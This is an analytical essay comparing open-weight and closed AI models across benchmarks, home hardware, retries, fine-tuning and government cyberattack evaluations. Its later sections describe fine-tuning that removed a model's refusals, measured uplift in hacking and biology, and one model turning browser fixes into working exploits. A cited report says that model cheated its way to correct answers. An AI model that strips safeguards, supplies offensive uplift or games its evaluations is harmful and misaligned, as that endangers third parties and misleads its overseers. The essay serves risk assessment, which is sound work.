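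Tests that people can do quickly give a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes an exercise in which researchers laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked AI models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The exercise grew into a benchmark with 60 photos of three builds. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and by September 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models about seven months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates about the same lag for hacking. The furniture test depends on images, so its lag could come from weaker vision, but it can't come from an inability to sustain long work.

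*WeirdML*, a benchmark run by Håvard Tveit Ihle, is a short multi-turn test, so it can't replace a single-turn one, but it has far fewer steps than most agent benchmarks. A model has to write a program that learns from unusual data, such as a cloud of 512 points in which only some trace the outline of a star or a square. It gets five attempts, sees the program's output and accuracy after each of the first four, and is scored on its best attempt. Most of the tasks are secret. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, names WeirdML along with ARC-AGI-2 as a test on which open-weight models are very far behind.

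Private tests and agent tests don't always show a wide gap between closed and open models. Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited* reports that Kimi K3 came third, behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, on the Vals Index, which uses private questions written by experts in fields such as law, tax and healthcare. K3 also did well in agent tests run by Artificial Analysis (2026). It came first on AutomationBench-AA with 53%. On GDPval-AA, a ranking for professional work, it scored 1668, compared with 1600 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1760 for Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, graders would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's about 63% of the time, and K3's to Opus 4.8's about 60% of the time.

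### Why might open-weight models do better on public tests?

The usual explanation is that their developers train more heavily towards well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI considers this plausible, and Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones. But nobody has shown that training towards benchmarks caused the difference between public and private scores. Private tests could also differ in subject or difficulty, as ARC-AGI-2 does.

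Lambert describes how such training could produce a lag even if no one copies test questions. Recent models learn much of their agent skill in training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. The richest developers pay very high prices for new environments, and others buy them later at a steep discount. Open-weight developers would then lag on whatever kind of task is newest, however many steps it takes. They could also keep up on any benchmark that someone can imitate as an environment. Lambert's account of the market is informed, but it includes no prices or sales figures and doesn't measure the market's effect on the lag.

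Another possible cause is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced large-scale attempts to Chinese developers, so the practice is real, but scaling01 notes that its extent and its contribution to the models are unknown. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that K3's weak mathematics and hacking scores could be signs of distillation. Those scores are poor evidence for it, because a developer's priorities can produce the same profile. Anthropic's own models, for example, were once strong at agentic programming and unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

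*How far behind are open models?* speculates that closed developers may also learn more from real use because they have more business customers, and infers that the gap on real work is probably larger than on private benchmarks. Lambert similarly expected open-weight models to struggle as frontier development moved into accounting, law and healthcare, where training data are harder to find than for programming. Kimi K3's third place on the Vals Index, which covers several of these fields, is some evidence against that prediction.

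Lambert views open-weight models favourably overall. He thinks it is naive to attribute their results to overfitting, because they also do unexpectedly well on many obscure benchmarks that nobody would bother to train for. In use, however, he finds them less robust than closed models, particularly with long inputs, and has to restart their agent sessions more often. This is one user's impression, but it directly supports the idea that open-weight models have particular trouble with long tasks.

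### Is agentic skill separate from general ability?

If a single general ability determined all benchmark scores, open-weight models couldn't have a special weakness at agent work. Correlations between benchmarks appear to support this idea. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so a model's rank on a mathematics test typically predicts its rank on a programming test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

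Much of that agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything, which produces a high correlation even if two current models have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives METR's time horizons and FrontierMath as examples of benchmarks on which current models differ despite high correlations. The study also sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so it didn't compare agent work with everything else.

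Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for what remains after removing the general trend. The method finds the weighted sum of scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains as much of the rest as possible. The first component gave positive weight to all the benchmarks and captured about half the variation. The second, which was barely distinguishable from noise, gave high positive weights to agent benchmarks, such as 0.42 for The Agent Company and 0.35 for OSWorld, and negative weights to vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4.

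The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, with GPT-5 last. All ten are closed. If the component is real, it reflects what each company chose to work on, and a closed model can be weak at agent work relative to its general ability. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence that developers have to work on each skill separately, since Anthropic's effort on agentic programming hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics.

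A larger statistical model gives stronger evidence for a separate agentic skill, but that evidence depends partly on the model's assumptions. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for each AI model instead of one. Benchmarks made up of long tasks, including SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, define one of these abilities. The other three correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and older question-answering tests. The statistical model predicts scores it was not fitted to much better with four abilities than with one.

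However, the data contain only 6% of the possible scores, or about six per test-taker on average. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. The data also include human scores. Most people do nearly perfectly on the abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science, whereas many AI models show the reverse. A single ability can't fit both patterns, so some of the improvement may come from separating people from machines, not from anything to do with agents.

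Other studies disagree about the number of abilities, as *ADELE technical blog* points out. One analysis from 2023 found three abilities in language models, and another found only one. A separate agentic ability would explain the gap only if open-weight models were further behind on it than on other abilities, which none of these analyses tested.

### An experiment that would settle the question

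A decisive test would use the same kind of held-out task at several lengths, with steps of equal difficulty. Testers could write many small secret problems, such as correcting one function in an unfamiliar program, and measure how often each model solves each problem on its own. They could then chain 4, 16 or 64 problems together, so that each solution becomes the input to the next problem. All the models would need the same tools and enough time and tokens to finish, and the open-weight ones would need a reliable host.

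The most informative comparison would be between an open-weight model and an older closed model that solves the single problems equally often. Suppose both get 98% right. If length creates no extra difficulty for either, both should complete about half of the 34-step chains. If the open-weight model's accuracy falls to 96% after the first step, it will complete only about a quarter. The problems' secrecy, age or subject could hardly explain such a difference, because those would be the same at every length. To measure the effect of publicity, the testers could publish half of the problem types in advance and see whether later models improve more on those than on the rest.

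*Agentic WeirdML* comes close to part of this design. It keeps WeirdML's 17 tasks and grading, but lets an agent explore the data and test programs before using its five attempts. In the ordinary version, GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.4%. As agents they scored 88.3% and 87.9%, so the gap fell from 8.5 points to 0.4. Both agent scores were near 92.3%, the average of the best score any model had achieved on each task, which left little room for a gap. Still, more steps can apparently make a task easier, because an agent can check its work before submitting an answer. The test included no open-weight model, and it gave agents more freedom without lengthening the required work.

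By the usual statistical standards, about 60 chains per model would be enough for the full experiment to detect a difference between 50% and 25%. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% would take about 390, several times as many tasks as most long-horizon benchmarks contain.

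## What can someone who holds the weights get out of a model?

A benchmark score measures a model as one tester ran it, with that tester's hardware and budget. Someone who downloads the weights may get less out of the same model, because a home machine has too little memory for the largest models or for the long record an agent builds up. They may also get more, because they can retry a task hundreds of times, write a better scaffold or train the model further without anyone's permission.

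### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card trailed the best models overall. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured the average gap between the lines in months. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a broad set of exam questions), 6.3 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and 12.4 on LMArena, where people type their own requests and vote for the better of two replies. On these measures, anyone with a card that cost less than $2,500 could run a model that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier.

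None of the four measures was a long agent task. Epoch AI also warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) nevertheless concluded that frontier capabilities are likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". Checking that conclusion for agent work requires agent scores, which developers published for models of this size in 2026.

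The table below gives four examples, in percent. Google DeepMind reported the science score for its Gemma 4 31B. All the other figures come from Alibaba, whose Qwen team tested Gemma alongside Qwen3.6-27B. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* gives Alibaba's results for its newer model and for Meta's Muse Glimmer.

| Model | Weights | GPQA Diamond (single-turn) | SWE-bench Pro (agent) | Terminal-Bench (agent) |
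|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 84.3 | 35.7 | 42.9 (version 2.0) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 87.8 | 53.5 | 59.3 (version 2.0) |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 83.5 | 51.2 | 51.7 (version 2.1) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 89.2 | 61.7 | 73.0 (version 2.1) |

The four models are within six points of each other on the science questions but 26 points apart on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. Gemma leads Muse Glimmer by 0.8 points on science but trails it by 15.5 on software, probably because Meta designed Muse Glimmer for agent work. Openness and hardware can't explain the difference, since both are open-weight models of about the same size.

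By Alibaba's figures, small models are close behind closed ones at agent work. Qwen3.6-27B, from April 2026, scored the same as Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and trailed it by less than four points on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.5 was then five months old, so the lag was slightly shorter than any of the four that Epoch AI had measured in 2025. But Alibaba had a lot of control over the test. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*, the company used its own scaffold for the SWE-bench tasks and corrected some SWE-bench Pro tasks that it considered faulty, although it retested the other models on the corrected set.

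Scores from outside evaluators are less favorable but still high for models of this size. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Muse Glimmer about 35 points on its index, five more than Gemma 4 31B and about the same as Kimi K2.5, which has 33 times as many weights. Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か* (2026) relays a forum commenter's comparison of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In that comparison, Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, scored 153 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 152, which implies that the open model lagged by nearly nine months.

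Other users in the same discussion disputed that the two models are equal in practice. One complained that Qwen3.8-27B gets stuck in loops, repeating phrases such as "Hmm, no" and "wait!", and compared it to Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models. Another, who designs radio and signal-processing systems, found open-weight models far behind on engineering and used them only for side jobs such as Python scripts. A third, however, got a compressed version of the newer Qwen4 to write a working note-taking app on a gaming PC. These are anecdotes, but they fit the pattern of a model that handles self-contained jobs well and is less dependable on hard ones.

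### What a long task does to memory

A model that fits on a card for a short task may not fit for a long one. The card has to hold the weights, some working space for the software, and the stored context, which is a set of numbers for every token the model has read or written. The model uses these numbers to produce the next token. The stored context grows with each file the agent opens and each command it runs.

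memory = weights + stored context + overhead

Uncompressed, at two bytes per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 gigabytes, which is more than any gaming card holds. Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes per weight for a model compressed to four bits, and about 2 GiB of overhead (a GiB, or gibibyte, is 2³⁰ bytes). The weights then take 13.6 GiB. According to Qwen's description, 16 of the model's 64 layers store something new for every token. Each of them has 4 heads, and each head stores two lists of 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, the stored context grows by

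2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes = 65,536 bytes, or 64 KiB, per token

The model accepts up to 262,144 tokens of context, which would take 16 GiB of memory, more than the weights. The next table shows how much of that context fits on two popular cards. Storing each number in one byte instead of two doubles how many tokens fit.

| Card | Usable memory | Left for context | Tokens at 2 bytes | Tokens at 1 byte |
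|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 22.4 GiB | 6.8 GiB | about 111,000 | about 222,000 |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 29.8 GiB | 14.2 GiB | about 233,000 | 262,144 (the model's limit) |

Alibaba gave the model 200,000 tokens of context for the SWE-bench tests and 256,000 for Terminal-Bench. The owner of an RTX 4090 can match the first setting only by compressing the stored context, and can't match the second even then. If each step of a job adds 2,000 tokens, a 111,000-token context fills after about 55 steps. The scenarios in AgencyBench took about 90 tool calls on average. Once the context is full, the agent has to delete or summarize its earlier work, and it may lose a detail it needs later.

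Some models reach their context limit before they fill the card's memory. Muse Glimmer accepts only 131,000 tokens, half as many as Qwen3.6 or Gemma 4. In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka considers this limit reasonable but perhaps somewhat short for agents.

The memory problem was much worse a year earlier. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate assumed an older design that stored more than 25 times as much per token as Qwen3.6-27B does at the same precision, and the estimate allowed for only 8,000 tokens of context. At 20,000 tokens, which reasoning models were already reaching in single answers, the stored context alone would have taken about 15 GiB, and a 27-billion-weight model would no longer have fitted on an RTX 4090. Epoch's finding that home users were 6 to 12 months behind therefore applied to short tasks, both because of the memory limit and because of the benchmarks it used.

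Compression could also do more harm on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose, for illustration, that it lowers a model's accuracy from 99.5% to 99.3% per step. The drop would be hard to notice on single questions. But if errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail, the length of task that the model completes half the time falls from 138 steps to 99. To measure the real effect, testers would have to run the same agent tasks on the full and the compressed weights, and Alibaba's results for Qwen3.6-27B include no such comparison. Epoch AI expects compression below four bits to reduce quality significantly.

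### Home machines and rented servers

Holding the compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, and context would need more memory. In practice, people run such models on purpose-built servers, which they can own, rent by the hour or use through a hosting company. Someone who loads the weights onto a rented server has as much control over the model as someone who owns the server, so a criminal group with some money isn't limited to models small enough to run at home.

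The two kinds of hardware are also becoming less distinct. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (December 2026) reported that Axel Labs had run a model with 748 billion weights on a single RTX 4090 by keeping much of the model in the computer's ordinary memory. DeepSeek's model was the best from an open-weight developer on Multi-step SWE, the test made up of long software projects. At half a byte per weight, it would need at least 374 gigabytes of memory, which is far more than a normal PC has, but one person can still buy a machine with that much.

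Epoch AI notes that running a model this way usually makes it much slower. The slowdown matters more for agents than for chatbots. A 500-token reply takes 10 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 100 seconds at 5, which a patient user might accept. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens for a job would need a little over an hour at the higher speed and about 11 hours at the lower one. More memory doesn't always solve the problem. *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, from Tom's Hardware, found severe bottlenecks in the software that runs the model.

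### Trying again

People who run their own model can repeat a task as often as they can afford and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 20% of the time would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. This would make a weak, cheap model a good substitute for a strong, expensive one.

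Real attempts are rarely independent in the way the formula requires. A model that always solves one task in five and never solves the others would score 20% on a single attempt and still score 20% with ten attempts at each task. Any variation in difficulty between tasks makes retries less useful than the formula predicts from the average score, and METR's repeated runs suggest that this variation is large.

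A post on the forum LessWrong, *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, used the formula to argue that Chinese open-weight models can match the best American ones on METR's tasks if users simply run them twice. The argument starts from METR's fitted curves. On tasks that take a person 92 minutes, OpenAI's o3 has a 50% chance of success and DeepSeek-R1-0528 has about 33%. Two independent runs of the DeepSeek model would succeed at least once with a probability of

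1 − (1 − 0.33)² ≈ 55%

Two runs were enough for most of the pairs the post compared. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level, where the curves imply that about four were needed. The Chinese models cost so much less that two runs were still cheaper than one run of the American model.

A commenter objected that the calculation assumes independence, and that if runs really were independent, the American models would also be far more capable than their scores suggest. Two runs of o3 would then have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, and DeepSeek's model would need four runs to match that. The post's author rechecked the results for individual tasks and agreed that the method was flawed. Beyond a certain length, Kimi almost always failed at tasks that the best closed models sometimes completed, so more runs would have added little. The author still expected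 retries to help on tasks that both models can do.

The user must also be able to recognize a success. Software can check whether a program passes a set of tests, but it usually can't check a legal opinion or a research proof. One substitute for checking is to run the model many times and choose its most common answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, tried this on biology questions and found that running the model more times did not raise the score.

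The same study measured retries on hacking puzzles, where success is easy to check because each puzzle hides a secret string of text. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. If every puzzle were equally hard, a model with a 20% chance on each attempt would need only seven. The much higher estimate suggests that the model could barely solve many of the puzzles. Hundreds of attempts may be practical for a well-funded group that searches public code for flaws on its own machines, but they would probably attract attention on someone else's live network.

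Falling prices make retries more attractive each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Open-weight models also often cost less than closed ones. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, twelve runs of Kimi K3 would have cost about as much as one run of GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3 solved 22% of the tasks with one run at each, and the formula predicts that it would solve 95% with twelve, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score. The true figure is almost certainly much lower, for the same reason that the estimate for two runs was wrong. But even a modest gain from retries would narrow the gap at equal cost, and a leaderboard of single runs doesn't show this.

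### Scaffolds and token budgets

A better scaffold can help both open-weight and closed models. In Li and colleagues' scaffold comparison for AgencyBench, using each model's best scaffold instead of the benchmark's own raised the average score by 6.4 points for the three open-weight models and 7.5 for the three closed ones. The gap between the groups hardly changed, although much of the closed models' gain came from Claude Opus 4.5.

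The gains are hard to predict for any single model. MiniMax M2 scored 8.6 points higher in Anthropic's agent software than in the benchmark's scaffold, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored 5.9 points lower in Anthropic's software and 12.8 points lower in OpenAI's. Li and colleagues suggest that some open-weight developers may have trained their models to work with Anthropic's software. A user who downloads a model and connects it to a popular agent program could therefore get a better result than the published one or a much worse one.

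In this test, the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the number of tokens used. Kimi K2 Thinking used 2.8 million tokens per scenario, more than three of the five closed models, but scored lower than all five. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-235B each used 1.2 million, but Grok scored 44% and Qwen 27%. These figures don't show how much one model would gain from using more tokens, because each model's own behavior determined how much it wrote. They suggest, though, that stopping too soon doesn't fully explain why the open-weight models were behind.

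Wallace and colleagues tested a more direct way to use extra computing on hacking puzzles. At each step, the model generated several actions and chose the one it rated highest. This raised scores only slightly. No method they tried beyond their main training run, including a modest number of retries, added more than four percentage points.

### Further training

Someone who holds the weights can also change the model. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had good engineers and several million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make one version that no longer refused requests, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible at biology or hacking.

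Removing the model's refusals was easy. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on ordinary benchmarks such as GPQA did not fall. Making it more capable was harder, though its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On four outside tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3.

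Training on hacking puzzles made almost no difference. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and o3 did at least as well as the trained model on every hacking test. Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on five simulated networks that require an attacker to chain many steps. All the models, including o3, failed on all five unless they received hints.

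The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, gave up on promising approaches too early, and sometimes guessed an answer instead of continuing, rather than because it knew too little about security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for general agent work, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that a little more training in one field didn't fix such problems. A lack of agentic skill seems to have limited this model's performance, and that skill would also have been the hardest thing for an outsider to add.

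According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the specially trained versions did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, a model at that level would give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The conclusion calls for some caution because OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and that their scaffolds were simple. A determined group might have got more out of the model.

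The results are also specific to a 2025 model with a METR time horizon of 45 minutes, and later open-weight models start from a much higher level. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Further training can also add a great deal when a developer does it on a large scale, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gpt-oss study is evidence that a few million dollars of extra training added little to one model that had already had a lot of it, but the same money might add more to a model whose developer had done less.

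### Do published scores flatter open-weight models or underrate them?

Independent testers may not get the best performance out of open-weight models, as METR warned about its own results. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a training run that they didn't give to DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3, so they say their comparison underestimates the worst those models could do. The underestimate strengthens their claim that gpt-oss added little to the existing risk, but it also means the existing open-weight models were more dangerous than their scores showed.

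Faulty hosting, already a concern in METR's tests, can cause a similar error. Li and colleagues accessed every model in AgencyBench through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies. A fault that spoils one step in 500 would barely affect scores on single questions, but it would ruin 16% of 90-step tasks if the agent couldn't recover. Bad hosting could therefore make open-weight models look especially weak at long tasks even when the weights are fine.

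Developers' own figures err in the other direction, and can err further on agent benchmarks. Google reported 84.3% for Gemma 4 31B on GPQA Diamond and 76.9% on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service conversations. Design for Online's *Google: Gemma 4 31B* lists Artificial Analysis's scores for the same model as 85.7% and 59.9%. The outside score was slightly higher on the single-turn test and 17 points lower on the agent test. Google averaged three sets of τ²-bench tasks, and a different selection could account for much of that difference. But developers can choose tasks, scaffolds, time limits and context lengths that favour their own models, and single-turn tests offer fewer such choices.

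The net effect of these errors depends on who is using the model. A home user has less memory than the testers had and often runs a compressed model in an untested scaffold, so even an independent agent score probably overstates how well the model will do for them on long jobs. A well-funded team with its own servers can choose the best scaffold, avoid faulty hosts and retry any task whose result a computer can check, so an independent score from a single run is closer to the minimum it can expect.

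## How far behind are open models at whole cyberattacks?

Among dangerous capabilities, hacking has the best evidence for comparing short tasks with long ones, because evaluators have tested the same models on separate skills and on complete attacks. A separate skill might be finding the flaw in one program. A complete attack requires many such steps, each building on the ones before, until the attacker controls a network or has the data it wanted. If open-weight models have particular trouble with long tasks, they should be further behind closed models on complete attacks than on separate skills.

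### Seventy tasks and one simulated network

In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on separate hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a complete attack.

The 70 separate tasks include finding flaws in software, attacking websites, breaking weak encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of them suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight require at least ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts per task, each with up to 2.5 million tokens. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 still matched both closed models.

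A model can use millions of tokens on one of these tasks, so they are not single-turn questions. Comparing shorter and longer work in the same field, by the same tester, isolates the effect of length better than comparing science questions with programming jobs.

The complete attack takes place on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network built for such tests) that imitates a company's network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its result is the average number of steps it completed per run.

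GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a larger drop between the separate tasks and the range. It matched Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks, though that model was five months older than DeepSeek's. On the range it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than DeepSeek's model and behind the leading closed models at hacking.

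Both open-weight models therefore did relatively worse on the complete attack. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results on separate tasks because it has only a few ranges, although its other ranges gave broadly similar results. The step counts also don't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for one particular step or because it couldn't keep planning and acting over a long attack. Length itself would be the problem only in the second case. GLM-5.2's runs fit the first explanation slightly better, since it kept level with a stronger model for 11 steps instead of falling behind gradually.

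The difference between four months and seven is also smaller than it seems, because it reflects a single model release. GLM-5.2 fell from the level of Opus 4.6 to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, when the test changed from separate tasks to a complete attack. When closed models come out a few months apart, a small change in score can add or remove a few months of lag.

Open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests, so even the longer figure for the newer models was near the low end of that span. The newer models were also much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro, although the extra runs would help little if the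 model always stalled at about the same step. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lags may be slightly shorter.

All these comparisons match open-weight models with closed ones from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that the measured lags could not be used to predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce those jumps.

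### Kimi K3 and the last steps of an attack

Kimi K3 was the next open-weight model tested this way. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, a few days before the weights were due for release. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

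A small difference in the success rate at each step could produce a gap this large. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the run, a model that averaged 17 steps would have a 96% chance of success at each step, and one that averaged 28.5 would have a chance of about 99.3%. In practice, an agent can keep trying until it runs out of tokens, and GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, which suggests that a few hard steps stop the weaker models.

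Ten runs are too few to measure completion rates well. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If Kimi K3 and the closed model with six completions were equally good, a difference this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The average step counts are better evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind, because they also count progress made in failed runs.

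Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in time than these figures suggest. GPT-5.5, released in April, was only the second model of any kind to complete the range. It succeeded in two of ten runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten about three months later, a statistically indistinguishable result. It was therefore about three months behind in being able to complete the attack at all, but further behind in how often it succeeded, because the best closed models had become much more reliable by then.

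The joint assessment found a sharper difference in building exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available credit, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the target run any program. The most capable models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

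Most of that difference disappears when the score includes partial credit. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the credit, less than twice Kimi K3's share. But an attacker who needs a working exploit gets nothing from completing only the earlier stages, and Kimi K3's success rate at producing a working exploit was zero.

Kimi K3 could fail all 41 exploit tasks and still complete an attack on a network because the test network, unlike Chrome, was deliberately built with a route through it. ExploitBench was also the only test the assessors used to estimate Kimi K3's overall hacking ability, because the way the model was hosted limited what they could run. They gave that estimate a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

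### Shorter lags in cyber than overall

CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months, compared with about six months overall. All the current hacking tests in that assessment are agent benchmarks, while the overall estimate also uses single-turn science and mathematics questions. If multi-step work were the main weakness of open-weight models, the hacking lag should have been longer than the overall lag.

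The short lag of four months is consistent with the wide gaps in CAISI's hacking scores, such as GPT-5.5's 31-point lead on hacking puzzles, because closed models made their large jump in April, during those four months. GLM-5.2 could match the best closed model of February and still be far below the best one of June.

CAISI's hacking tests don't include an attack on a whole network, so they are closer to AISI's separate tasks than to The Last Ones. Both institutes find a lag of about four months on such tests. Only AISI's figure of "almost seven" months supports a longer lag for complete attacks, and it is close to CAISI's overall lag of six months. The evidence on GLM-5.2 is therefore compatible with a small extra lag on complete attacks, but it gives no reason to think that all agent work in this field has one.

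### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after training it to find flaws through practice in controlled environments. The company considered the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave only selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

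The size of the remaining gap depended on how much of an attack the test covered. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws, slightly above the closed models Claude Mythos 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitBench, which gives credit for exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than twice GLM-5.2's 24.4%, but Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5%. Those scores give the closed models about three times GLM-5.3's odds of earning credit.

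Z.ai published those scores itself, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a large improvement. It concluded in October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The security company Irregular ran the test closest to a complete attack. The test's 13 scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover when an approach fails. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In the completed attacks, it worked across several machines and repaired its own tools when they failed. In a separate assessment, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios,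 according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

The two sets of scenarios were not identical, so the results don't give an exact gap. But nine out of ten against three out of thirteen is a much larger difference than on CyberGym, and the choice of scenarios would have to be very uneven to produce it. Part of the difference comes from the choice of closed model, because GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's older results allow an estimate of the lag in months. Closed models had started on the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3, so the lag on this kind of attack was probably no more than eight months.

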